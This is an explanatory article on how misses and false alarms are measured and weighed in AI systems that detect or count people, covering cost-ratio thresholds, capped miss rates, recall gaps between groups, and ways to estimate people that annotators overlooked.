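# Missed people and false alarms: error costs in AI systems that detect or count people who need protection

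## Missed people and false alarms: the basic terms

Software that detects people uses images or other sensor readings to mark where a person appears to be. Carmakers use it to make vehicles brake for pedestrians, search teams run it on drone photographs of forest and rubble, and armed forces need the same ability to judge whether civilians are near a target. Here, a protected person means anyone the system is meant to detect so that they are not harmed or left without help. The law of war uses the same term for a narrower group. A miss, or false negative, is a person who is present but whom the system does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of a person where there is none.

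Misses have occurred in all three fields. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman 20 feet along the road while one of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which reconstructs the crash from the investigation reports. In New Zealand in February 2020, a drone filmed a missing woman's backpack, but the drone team noticed it only when they reviewed the footage a day later (New Zealand Police, 2021). In Kabul in August 2021, video showed a child in a compound two minutes before an American drone strike killed ten civilians, but nobody watching saw the child, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

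The observers in New Zealand and Kabul were people rather than software, and the New Zealand team overlooked a bag rather than a body. In every case, though, nothing happened at the moment of the error to reveal it. A false alarm makes something happen, such as a car braking or a searcher opening a photograph and finding a tree stump, but a miss looks the same as an empty scene. The robotaxi's software briefly detected the woman's legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them, and the car stopped dragging her because a wheel was slipping. The misses came to light because somebody went back and looked. The Air Force inspector general who reviewed the Kabul video said of the child, in Euronews' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), "You have to be like, no kidding, looking for it."

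Even after people check the images, it can be unclear whether a search missed someone. After the hiker Patricia Wu-Murad disappeared on a mountain trail in Japan in 2023, a research team ran detection software over 18,759 drone images. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) reports that one model narrowed these to 1,377, that people inspected those and passed four to the search teams, and that nobody found her. According to CBS News' *Connecticut woman's remains found over 2 years after she went missing*, a fisherman found her backpack in September 2024, on a different trail from the one her family had first believed she was walking, and her remains were found later. It is unknown whether she was in any of the images, so we cannot tell whether the search missed her or there was nobody to find.

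A manufacturer can add a second detector that watches for poor visibility and warns the driver, but that detector also has misses. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, includes such a detector. In the crashes that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed for *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect conditions such as glare that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. When NHTSA opened the case, it noted that one of the crashes that prompted the investigation had killed a pedestrian. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of such crashes. It has since moved the case to a fuller engineering analysis.

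### From image to report

A detector starts by proposing candidate boxes, rectangles that might each enclose a person. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, sort general-purpose detectors into two families. Two-stage detectors pick out promising regions and then classify each one, while one-stage detectors do everything in a single pass, which is faster but less accurate. Both kinds give every box a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is used to rank the candidates. These scores are not necessarily probabilities. A score of 0.3 means that about 30 in 100 candidates with that score are real people only if the detector is calibrated.

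Whoever builds or runs the system then sets a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. A person can therefore go unreported either because no box covered them or because their box scored too low. Lowering the threshold recovers only people whose box scored too low.

To score a detector, an evaluator needs the ground truth, a record of who was really there, usually in the form of boxes that people have drawn by hand. The evaluator compares the two sets of boxes by intersection over union: the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. Identical boxes give 1 and boxes that do not touch give 0. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, spell out the usual procedure:

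1. Sort the reported boxes by score, highest first.
2. Match each box to the real person it overlaps most, provided the overlap is at least 0.5.
3. Count any further box on the same person as a false alarm, and likewise any box that overlaps nobody enough.
4. Count every person still unmatched at the end as a miss.

The 0.5 threshold is a convention, and the same error in a box's position is more likely to fail it when the person is small or distant. If a person's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the reported box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the left, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. The overlap is 0.6, so the evaluator counts the person as found. If the person's box is only 20 by 50 pixels, the same 10-pixel error reduces the overlap to 0.33. The evaluator then records both a miss and a false alarm, although half of the reported box lies within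 the true one.

The ground truth also leaves some people out. Li and colleagues followed standard practice and labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing hiding them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues worked with people taller than 60 pixels. If a detector fails to find someone who isn't labelled, the failure doesn't count as a miss.

### The terms on 100 people

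Suppose a detector examines 10,000 images. One hundred of them contain one person each, 80 adults and 20 children, and the other 9,900 contain no one. The figures below are invented and show the same detector's results at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults found (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Children found (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| People missed (of 100) | 16 | 8 |
| False alarms | 16 | 92 |
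| Reports in all | 100 | 184 |
| Recall | 84% | 92% |
| Precision | 84% | 50% |
| Recall gap between adults and children | 30 points | 15 points |

Recall is the share of people present whom the system finds, and the miss rate is one minus recall. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds 84 of 100 people, so its recall is 84% and its miss rate is 16%. Precision is the share of reports that are real people. At 0.2, the detector makes 184 reports and 92 are right, so its precision is 50%. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 finds eight more people but adds 76 false alarms, or nine to ten for each extra person found. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost ratio, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, which the table does not give.

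The base rate is how often a person is present in the images the system examines, here 1 image in 100. It affects precision but not recall. If the same detector, at a threshold of 0.5, examines 100,000 images containing the same 100 people, it still finds 84. But there are now about ten times as many empty images, so it raises about 160 false alarms instead of 16, and precision falls from 84% to about 34%. Precision measured on a busy street is therefore a poor guide to precision for a drone over a forest, even if the software is identical.

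The recall gap is the difference in recall between two groups. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds 90% of adults and 60% of children, a gap of 30 points. The 60% is also its worst-group recall, the recall for the group it finds least often. Fairness papers call the gap the equal opportunity difference but differ on its sign. Li and colleagues subtract the advantaged group's recall from the disadvantaged group's, so a negative number means the disadvantaged group fares worse. Khoshkdahan and colleagues subtract miss rates, which makes the same gap positive. The gap also changes with the threshold, from 30 points to 15 in the table, so a reported gap is incomplete without its threshold.

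The table splits the misses between adults and children but not the false alarms. A false alarm is set off by something like a shadow or a signpost, which has no age, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues rule out fairness measures that need false alarms by group. Li and colleagues add the practical reason that some apparent false alarms are real people, small or hidden pedestrians whom the record leaves out.

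### Detecting and counting

Detection means determining whether someone is present, and counting means determining how many people there are. A relief agency ordering food can use a count without knowing who is in which tent, but a driver needs to know about the specific person in the lane.

A count can be right while the detection behind it is poor. At the threshold of 0.5, the detector in the table made 100 reports, and there were 100 people, but it missed 16 of them and 16 of its reports were false alarms. Recall and precision are equal in that column because the ratio of the count to the true number always equals recall divided by precision. If the 16 missed people are all in one building and the 16 false alarms are all in another, the total is still correct, but anyone who relies on the map will overlook 16 people in the first building and search for 16 who aren't in the second.

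When false alarms cancel out missed people in a total, they can also hide a recall gap. Eight of the 16 missed people in the table were children, and the false alarms that offset these misses did not correspond to real people. Neither fact is visible from the total number of reports.

With video, recall can be measured per frame or per person, and the two can differ widely in either direction. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (Aly and ElAarag, 2026) describes a crossing signal that gives slow walkers more time, and its simulation assumes that the detector misses a person in any single frame with probability 0.26. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing someone in ten consecutive frames, a third of a second at 30 frames per second, would be about one in 700,000. In real video they are not independent. A parked van that hides a child in one frame still hides the child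 in the next, and the woman's legs stayed in the robotaxi's camera view throughout the event without the software ever classifying them. Video can also inflate counts, because one pedestrian is counted several hundred times unless a tracker links the frames.

### Mean average precision

Papers on detection usually lead with a single score, mean average precision (mAP). To get average precision for one category of object, the evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall at each step, and takes the area under the curve. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) calls this the de facto standard. The "mean" is an average over all the categories in the test, such as person, car and bicycle. Evaluators often also average over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, as *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous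 Driving* (2020) describes. Each of these averages discards information that matters for protected persons.

Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers every threshold, but a working system runs at only one. Oksuz and colleagues show three detectors with the same average precision but quite different curves. Detectors with the same score can also miss very different numbers of people. For example, one detector might find 60 of 100 people and never raise a false alarm, while another finds all 100 but four in ten of its reports are false at every threshold. Both score 0.6, but the first misses 40 people, while the second misses none and raises about 67 false alarms.

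*Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) raises a similar objection: mAP suits a system with a separate threshold for each category, but can misstate accuracy when all categories must share one threshold. It proposes instead reporting the value of average recall and average precision at the threshold where the two are equal. For a single category, the count is correct at that threshold. This makes it a reasonable threshold for counting, but an arbitrary one when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

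When mAP is averaged over several overlap requirements, it measures both whether a detector finds people and how accurately it draws boxes around them. At a requirement of 0.9, a person inside a loose box counts as missed. A car can still brake for a loosely boxed person, so a detector can score lower on mAP while finding just as many people.

The category "person" also pools everyone, so its recall is an average across groups, weighted by how many people from each group the test contains. If a group makes up 5 of the 100 people in the test and the detector misses all of them, recall can still reach 95% and average precision can still reach 0.95. If the detector is perfect on nine other categories, the average over all ten can be 0.995. The rarer a group is in the test images, the less missing it lowers the score, and if the images contain no one from the group, the score is not affected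 at all.

An evaluator can compute average precision for each group separately, as *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) did for pedestrians with lighter and darker skin. But precision depends on false alarms, which belong to no group. If the evaluator counts all 16 false alarms in the table against adults and again against children, precision is 82% for adults and 43% for children. Even if the detector found 18 of the 20 children, the same 90% as for adults, precision for children would be only 53%, because there are fewer children. Reporting recall by group at a stated threshold avoids this problem.

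The share of people a detector finds is its recall, which is easy to confuse with its mAP. Aly and ElAarag list a "detection rate" of 0.756 among the settings of their crossing signal, but that number is the detector's mAP at an overlap of 0.5. The same list gives a miss rate of 0.26, so the recall is 0.74, and their simulation correctly uses the miss rate to generate its misses. The mAP and recall happen to be close here, but they would have been 40 points apart for the detector that found all 100 people and scored 0.6.

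## Deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm

The better of the two thresholds in the table of 100 people depends on the cost ratio. A simple formula turns a ratio into a threshold, but someone has to judge what the ratio should be, and people can reasonably disagree.

### From two costs to a threshold

A detector can report a person or report no one, and either result can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. A cost matrix lists the cost of each. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explained how to use one and noted that costs can be measured in things other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness. In the simplest matrix for a person detector, correct results have zero cost.

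| | Person present | Nobody present |
|---|---|---|
| System reports a person | 0 | C_FA |
| System stays silent | C_miss | 0 |

Suppose a calibrated detector gives a box a probability p of containing a person. A report costs C_FA if the box is empty, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of reporting is (1 − p) × C_FA. The expected cost of silence is p × C_miss. Reporting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FA is less than p × C_miss, and solving for p gives the rule:

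report a person when p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the system should report any box whose probability p of containing a person is above 1/101, or about 0.0099. It should therefore report a box that is 98% likely to be empty. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. It is 0.5 when the errors are equally bad, about 0.09 at a ratio of 10, and about 0.001 at a ratio of 1,000. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro (2015), in *Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification Part I*, write the same rule in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). In log-odds, the threshold is 0 when the errors are equally bad and falls by about 2.3 with each tenfold rise in the ratio.

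The matrix above assigns no cost to a correct report, but braking has a cost even when the pedestrian is real. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), which concerns the detection of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, includes the costs of all four outcomes. Its formula replaces C_FA with the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of correct silence, and C_miss with the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct report. If a stop costs 1 whether or not anyone is there, and a miss costs 100, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01, compared with 0.0099 when a correct report has no cost. If a miss costs only 2, the threshold is 0.5 rather than 0.33. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar cost model that dates from 1922, in which the best threshold for a calibrated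 model is the cost of acting divided by the loss from a miss.

Keeping all four costs also shows that a miss is only as bad as the harm that a report would have prevented. In the atrial fibrillation work, the threshold falls from 0.381 to 0.218 as the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, so the cost ratio rises from about 1.6 to 3.6. Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, the cost of approving a fraudulent card payment is the size of the payment. Missing a pedestrian in the car's own lane is worse than missing one on the far pavement, so a single ratio for a whole system is an average over very different cases.

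### When almost every image is empty

Suppose a drone's photographs are divided into 100,000 small patches, and one patch in 1,000 contains a person. A detector with 99% recall that raises a false alarm on 1% of empty patches finds 99 of the 100 people. It also raises 999 false alarms, because 99,900 patches are empty. Only 99 of its 1,098 reports are real, about 9%.

The detector can still be worth running. It raises about ten false alarms for each person found, so it is worth running if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if the ratio is below 10. The formula also gives how strong the evidence must be before the system reports a person. Before the detector examines a patch, the odds that a person is in it are 1 to 999. At a ratio of 100, the system should report once the odds reach 1 to 100, so the evidence in the patch must raise them about tenfold.

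If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.000999, so the system should report even a patch that offers no evidence either way, which has a probability of 0.001. It should still not report the patches that this detector clears, because only one of those 98,902 patches contains a person. Once a miss is more than about 99,000 times as bad, the best policy is to report every patch, which is the same as having no detector. Holding that no number of false alarms could outweigh a life therefore means, in effect, reporting every patch or never moving the car.

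Detectors vary widely in how many false alarms they raise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, tested four detectors that search for whatever the operator names in a text query. Before training the detectors on forest images, they ran them on 4,400 forest images with no people, using a score threshold of 0.25. One detector raised about 21 false alarms per image, two raised false alarms in 43% and 27% of the images, and the last raised none. Yet all four had an average precision for people of 54% to 58% on the full benchmark. A score of 0.25 may mean something different on each detector's scale, so the one with no false alarms isn't necessarily the best. After training on forest images, the detector that had raised 21 false alarms per image raised about 0.7.

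The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. If someone only has to look at a photograph for a minute, the 1,098 reports above take about 18 hours of one person's time, which ten volunteers can cover in an afternoon. If each alarm sends a team into the forest, the same number is unmanageable. Some false alarms are useful. When Kim and colleagues named only people in the query, between 63% and 79% of the false alarms from three of the detectors were on jackets, bags and other belongings that the researchers had left in the forest. A searcher would want to see those, as the overlooked backpack in New Zealand suggests.

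The formula treats each box as a separate decision, but the decisions depend on each other when follow-up is limited. A team that can check only 500 boxes should check the 500 with the highest probabilities, whatever the ratio. *Partial VOROS* (2025) gives a method for comparing classifiers when capacity is limited and the ratio is uncertain.

### Capping the miss rate instead

Many people would refuse to say how many needless stops are worth a child's life. They can avoid the question by fixing the highest miss rate they will accept and then, among the thresholds that keep to it, choosing the one with the fewest false alarms. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it for hypothesis tests. Written out, with α for the cap, it is:

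minimise the false alarm rate, subject to miss rate ≤ α

If misses are capped at 10%, the detector in the table of 100 people can run at a threshold of 0.2, where it misses 8%, but not at 0.5, where it misses 16%. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, gives two reasons for preferring a cap to a cost ratio. The cost approach requires someone to know the costs, and it does not guarantee any particular error rate.

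A threshold that meets a cap on the miss rate in a sample can still break it on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and chose for each the threshold at which the sample error just met a 5% cap. The true error rate was above 5% in about half of them. (They call the capped error "type I", which elsewhere usually means a false alarm. For a person detector, it is the miss.) Their remedy is to use examples held back from training to choose a stricter threshold, so that the chance of breaking the cap is itself small. By their formula, being 95% sure that the miss rate is under 5% takes at least 59 held-back examples of people, and with exactly 59 the threshold must be low enough to detect all of them.

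*Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach in driving. The researchers find the two costs hard to define, so they set an error budget instead, and mention 1% for undetected objects as an example. But the budget covers only the correct detections that their filter discards. If the detector proposes a box for 90 of 100 people and the filter discards 1% of those boxes, the system misses about 11 people.

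Setting a cap still means accepting some number of false alarms for each extra person found. In the table, moving to the lower threshold adds 9.5 false alarms per extra person, so whoever imposes the 10% cap has accepted that ratio. With a worse detector, the same cap might mean 95 false alarms per extra person, and nobody would have decided that this was acceptable. Anyone who sets a cap should therefore also check how many false alarms were added for each of the last few people found.

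*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows that capping one type of error can leave the other large, and proposes leaving some cases unclassified. A drone team can pass those images to a person, but a car approaching a dark shape has no time for that, and slowing down is about the closest it can get.

### Weighting a rare group

A detector can meet an overall cap on misses and still miss a much larger share of a small group. At a threshold of 0.2, the detector in the table misses no more than 10% of people overall but misses 4 of the 20 children. The same problem arises when a buyer chooses between detectors. Suppose 950 adults and 50 children use a street, and two detectors are available that raise the same number of false alarms. The figures are invented, and those ending in a half are averages.

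| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults missed (of 950) | 47.5 (5%) | 57 (6%) |
| Children missed (of 50) | 12.5 (25%) | 5 (10%) |
| People missed | 60 | 62 |
| Worst-group recall | 75% | 90% |
| Recall gap | 20 points | 4 points |

A misses two fewer people than B, so A is better if every person counts the same. B is better if the buyer goes by worst-group recall, and only B qualifies if the buyer requires a miss rate of at most 10% in every group. The buyer can also give children extra weight. Switching from A to B misses 9.5 more adults and 7.5 fewer children, so B is better if one child counts for more than about 1.27 adults (9.5/7.5). *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists the philosophical positions behind these choices as alternatives to strict equality. Maximin means giving priority to the worst-off group, sufficientarianism means trying to bring everyone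 up to a minimum, and prioritarianism means giving extra weight to those who are worse off.

Giving every miss equal weight leaves the fewest people missed, so a buyer who chooses B ought to be able to justify two more misses. The buyer could argue that a child has more years of life to lose. The buyer could also avoid comparing lives and point only to risk, since under A a child is five times as likely as an adult to go unseen.

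The headcount also depends on the mix of adults and children in the street. Once children make up more than 6.25% of the people, A is worse than B even by headcount. Outside a school, with 800 adults and 200 children, A misses 90 people and B misses 68. A carmaker cannot know the mix on every street where its cars will drive, so a small advantage for A on one assumed mix is a weak reason to choose it.

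Worst-group recall can also mislead, by favoring a detector that misses more people overall. Suppose detector C misses 9.9% of adults and 9.9% of children. Its worst-group recall is 90.1%, slightly higher than B's, but it misses 99 people where B misses 62. Capping each group's miss rate at 10% avoids this, because both detectors pass and the buyer can then choose B, which misses fewer people. But a slightly lower cap changes the result. At 9.9% only C would pass, and at 9.8% neither would.

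Rules for groups also may not protect the individuals inside them. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that enforcing even a maximin rule between groups can make the worst-off individuals worse off. A detector might find 90% of children overall but hardly any children in wheelchairs.

### When false alarms also kill

A car that brakes hard for a shadow can cause a crash behind it. A rescue team that digs in the wrong place loses time it could have spent digging in the right one. And people who receive mostly false alarms may start to ignore or suppress them, and so miss the correct ones. On this view, a high cost ratio could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

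The objection is right about the harm, but that harm should be counted in C_FA, which makes the ratio easier to defend. Suppose, using invented figures, that a missed pedestrian in the lane dies one time in five and that a needless emergency stop kills somebody one time in 2,000. If we count only deaths, we don't have to weigh a life against a delay. A miss is then 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold is about 0.0025. With a lower threshold, the extra stops would kill more people than they saved. Injuries, delays and passengers' discomfort would still need weighing, and they push the threshold up.

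### Working with an uncertain ratio

Real figures of this kind are hard to get, so critics object that a cost ratio is a guess presented as a calculation. The guess can change which policy is best. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) varied the cost of a robot's error from 0.5 to 20 times the cost of handing the task over to a fallback. At the low end, the best policy was to act on every prediction, and at the high end it was to hand over many of the tasks.

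Often, though, a rough range is enough. In the table of 100 people, the lower threshold is better for any ratio above 9.5, so someone who believes only that the ratio lies between 20 and 200 can choose the lower threshold without narrowing the range. The ratio needs a more precise estimate when the plausible range includes the break-even point.

The Brier score, a standard measure of how good a set of probabilities is, averages a model's losses over every possible cost ratio, including absurd ones. Flores and colleagues average only over a plausible interval. One example uses thresholds from 5% to 20%, which correspond to treating a miss as between 19 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes a similar approach, called cost curves. These plot a model's loss against the relative cost of the two errors, so that a reader can see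 where one model starts to do better than another.

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) describes two ways to get a range from people for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. One is to ask directly how many false alarms equal one miss. For auditors predicting bankruptcy, published estimates are about 35, and between 10 and 50. The other is to ask people to rank outcomes, which doesn't require them to name a number. Someone who prefers one miss and 60 false alarms to two misses and 10 false alarms considers a miss more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

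### Closing a gap by missing more adults

A buyer who asks for a recall gap of zero to protect children might not get a detector that finds more of them. Detector A can close the gap by missing 25% of adults as well, which raises the total from 60 people missed to 250. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that common fairness methods do it routinely.

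Their main example is software that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. The developer can raise recall for Black patients by changing their least certain "low risk" predictions to "high risk", which also leads to more needless scans. At some point, further changes of this kind reduce accuracy too much. The only way left to close the remaining gap is to change some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". More white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient benefits.

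Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to combining two goals, equal rates and the highest possible accuracy. Changing the answers the model is least sure of equalises rates with the least loss of accuracy, and both groups have such answers. The researchers ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the gap shrank partly because the better-served group did worse. They also cite computer vision work by Zietlow and others, in which most methods narrowed the gap by lowering average recall for every group. A report that gives only the gap does not show these losses.

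Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum rate for each group, which no one can meet by making another group worse off. *OxonFair* (2024), a toolkit, implements this idea, and one of its examples requires a recall of at least 0.7 for every group on medical images of skin. Setting such a minimum leads to more false alarms, and Mittelstadt and colleagues want designers to accept these and pay for the follow-up.

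Their method sets a separate threshold for each group, which is awkward for a pedestrian detector. The detector would have to identify a child in a faint box before determining whether the box contains a person at all. The practical options are to lower the threshold for everyone or to train the detector to do better on the group it misses most.

Choosing B over A is not clearly levelling down, since children gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a loss to one group only when it is necessary for another group's gain. So the buyer should ask whether some detector could find 90% of children and still find 95% of adults, with more false alarms. If so, B misses an extra 9.5 adults to avoid those alarms, and the cost ratio determines whether that is worth it. Losses are harder to avoid when resources are scarce. A detector can spot one pedestrian and still spot another, but a helicopter sent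 to one valley can't be in the next at the same time. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down made unavoidable by limited resources from levelling down caused by a fairness method.

### Who sets the ratio

Whoever picks the detection threshold also decides how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, whether or not they think of it that way. For a calibrated detector, a threshold of t means that a miss counts as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. The two errors count equally at a threshold of 0.5, and a miss counts as three times as bad at 0.25. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms, which aim for accuracy, in effect use 0.5. Researchers rarely question this. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the relevant papers reported accuracy, which counts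 both errors equally.

Few publications give a ratio for how much worse it is to miss a protected person than to raise a false alarm. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues offer a budget instead, and *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* leaves the practitioner to set the error costs. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) makes reducing misses the primary safety aim in training, but doesn't specify how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each miss avoided. The law of war requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but sets no numerical threshold for doubt.

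The people who choose the threshold also hear much more about false alarms than about misses. Passengers complain when a car brakes for nothing, and searchers complain when the system flags photographs of tree stumps as people. A miss usually draws no complaint because nobody knows about it. Unless somebody looks for misses, nearly all the pressure is to raise the threshold.

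## Finding out who the system missed

A detector's log lists what the detector reported, so checking it can reveal false alarms but not missed people. In the table of 100 people, checking the 100 reports made at a threshold of 0.5 gives the precision but not the recall, because the log does not show how many people were there. If the log also keeps boxes that scored between 0.2 and 0.5, checking those 84 boxes turns up eight of the 16 missed people. The other eight had lower-scoring boxes or no box.

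Spot-checking images in which the system reported nobody is effective only where people are common. The drone detector described earlier reported nobody in 98,902 image patches, one of which contained a person. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of those patches would have about a 1% chance of finding that person. Evaluators therefore usually establish the ground truth for a limited set of scenes and then run the detector on those.

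### Building the ground truth

Most ground truth comes from people drawing boxes on images, which is slow. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had annotators re-label pedestrians in KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in one German city. Drawing a box took 44 seconds on average. Deciding whether the box held a pedestrian took another 38 seconds of labour when 11 people answered one question, and 125 seconds with the most careful procedure.

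A second sensor can supply the record of who was there instead. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works in the dark, and thermal cameras pick up body heat. *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* (2020) explores a "pseudo ground truth" made from lidar alone and examines what precautions lidar's limitations require. Anyone the lidar misses will be missing from the record, so a second sensor helps only if it detects people the first one misses. A thermal camera may find someone in dark clothes at night whom a colour camera misses, but a parked van hides that person from both. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) warns against assuming that neural networks make independent errors, even when they use different data sources. Its results do not apply directly to sensors as different as cameras and lidar.

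In a staged test, the testers know who is present because they placed everyone there. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, filmed volunteers with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in a Montréal car park, and labelled about 28,000 images. The volunteers were graduate students, none of whom uses a mobility aid in daily life, and all filming took place on one day. The footage is good evidence of how a detector handles a wheelchair, but weaker evidence of how it handles people who depend on one. Testers can also drive a car at a dummy, which they could not do with a volunteer. Tests with volunteers and tests with dummies both include only situations that somebody thought of.

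Visiting the place can reveal people no camera could have seen, such as those inside a building, and investigators sometimes do this after air strikes. The US Census Bureau does something similar after each census. It surveys a sample of the population and sorts people into those in the census only, the survey only, or both, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* explains. These visits come after a delay, during which people move or die.

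### People the annotators overlooked

Annotators miss people too. In 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels, Penquitt and colleagues found another 228 pedestrians with no label, about one for every four labelled. That figure excludes people under 25 pixels tall and those mostly inside "don't care" areas, which KITTI's makers marked as containing unlabelled objects. The count ranges from 42 to 683 depending on the size limit, the areas included and how sure the annotators had to be.

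The same group then re-labelled objects of all kinds in four widely used datasets (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*). They estimate that the original labels missed 11% of visible objects in Cityscapes, 13% in COCO, 19% in Pascal VOC and 42% in KITTI, counting its "don't care" areas. Their own labels still miss between 4% and 12%. Most of the objects missing from the original labels are small or unclear. In KITTI, 22,710 objects lacked a label, but only 961 were at least 40 pixels tall and clear enough for annotators to agree strongly on what they were.

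Missing labels turn correct detections into false alarms, and a detector trained on incomplete labels can also learn to ignore the same people the annotators ignored. On KITTI's original labels, a detector trained on that dataset had an average recall of 82%, against 51% for Grounding DINO, a general detector that works from text queries. On the new labels, the trained detector fell to 37% and Grounding DINO rose to 62%. The "don't care" areas probably explain much of the fall, but a detector that ignores those areas can still miss real pedestrians.

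Finding a missing label takes longer than checking an existing one, because the reviewer has to search the whole image instead of looking at one box. A common shortcut is to run a detector and have people review only the boxes that match no label. *PanoPed* (2026), a dataset of pedestrians in panoramic video, used this method on every fifteenth frame. It kept only boxes that scored at least 0.6, which left 733 unmatched detections in 32 groups for review.

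That shortcut finds only people a detector proposes. In the 2025 KITTI work, one detector found 186 of 330 missing or badly placed labels and another found 260. With no minimum size, the detectors missed up to 66%. The 2026 study recovered at least 98% of the label errors in each dataset by reviewing every unmatched box from Grounding DINO, however low its score. But at most 2% of those boxes pointed to a real error, so reviewers would have to check at least 50 boxes per error.

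### Estimating how many people nobody marked

Two annotators who work separately can estimate how many people they both overlooked. Suppose annotator A marks 70 people, annotator B marks 60, and 42 people appear on both lists. Together they have marked 88. B found 42 of A's 70 people, or 60%. If B is equally good at finding everybody else, B's 60 marks are 60% of all the people present, so there are 100:

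people present ≈ (A's marks × B's marks) / marks in common = 70 × 60 / 42 = 100

About 12 people were therefore seen by neither. This is the capture-recapture method, which Petersen devised in 1896 to estimate fish numbers. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, give a more exact formula for the average number missed:

(A's marks − common + 1) × (B's marks − common + 1) / (common − 2) = 29 × 19 / 40 ≈ 14

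The standard deviation is about 6. The average is above 12 because the true number could be far higher than 12 but cannot fall below zero.

Suppose a detector finds 80 of the 88 marked people, for a measured recall of 91%. If it also missed the 12 people nobody marked, its true recall is 80%. If it found all 12, its true recall is 92%. The evaluator would have recorded any of the 12 it found as false alarms. The true recall is likely to be nearer 80%, because people whom two annotators overlooked are probably hard for software to find as well. If 20 people went unmarked, which is one standard deviation above the average, recall could be as low as 74%.

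The simple formula is unreliable for small groups. If A marks seven children and B marks six of those seven and no others, the formula estimates that there are exactly seven children and that none were overlooked. Webster and Kemp's version estimates that an average of 0.5 children were overlooked.

The calculation works only if the annotators can't see each other's marks. Penquitt and colleagues show each annotator the earlier marks and ask for any that are missing. That finds more people, but it makes the overlap unusable. A project could have two annotators label a sample of images independently for the calculation and use the more thorough method on the rest.

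*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses the same formula and lists its conditions. The two sources must be independent, the matching between them must be correct, everyone must have the same chance of being observed, and nobody may enter or leave the population. The last condition always holds for a photograph, but correct matching is harder to guarantee. If three of the 42 shared people fail to match because the two annotators' boxes overlap too little, the estimate rises from 100 to 108.

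### When both annotators miss the same people

The estimate assumes that everyone is equally easy to see, which is almost never true. Two people looking at the same photograph tend to both miss figures that are far away, in shadow or half behind a car. This makes the estimate too low, and the error can't be detected from the three counts.

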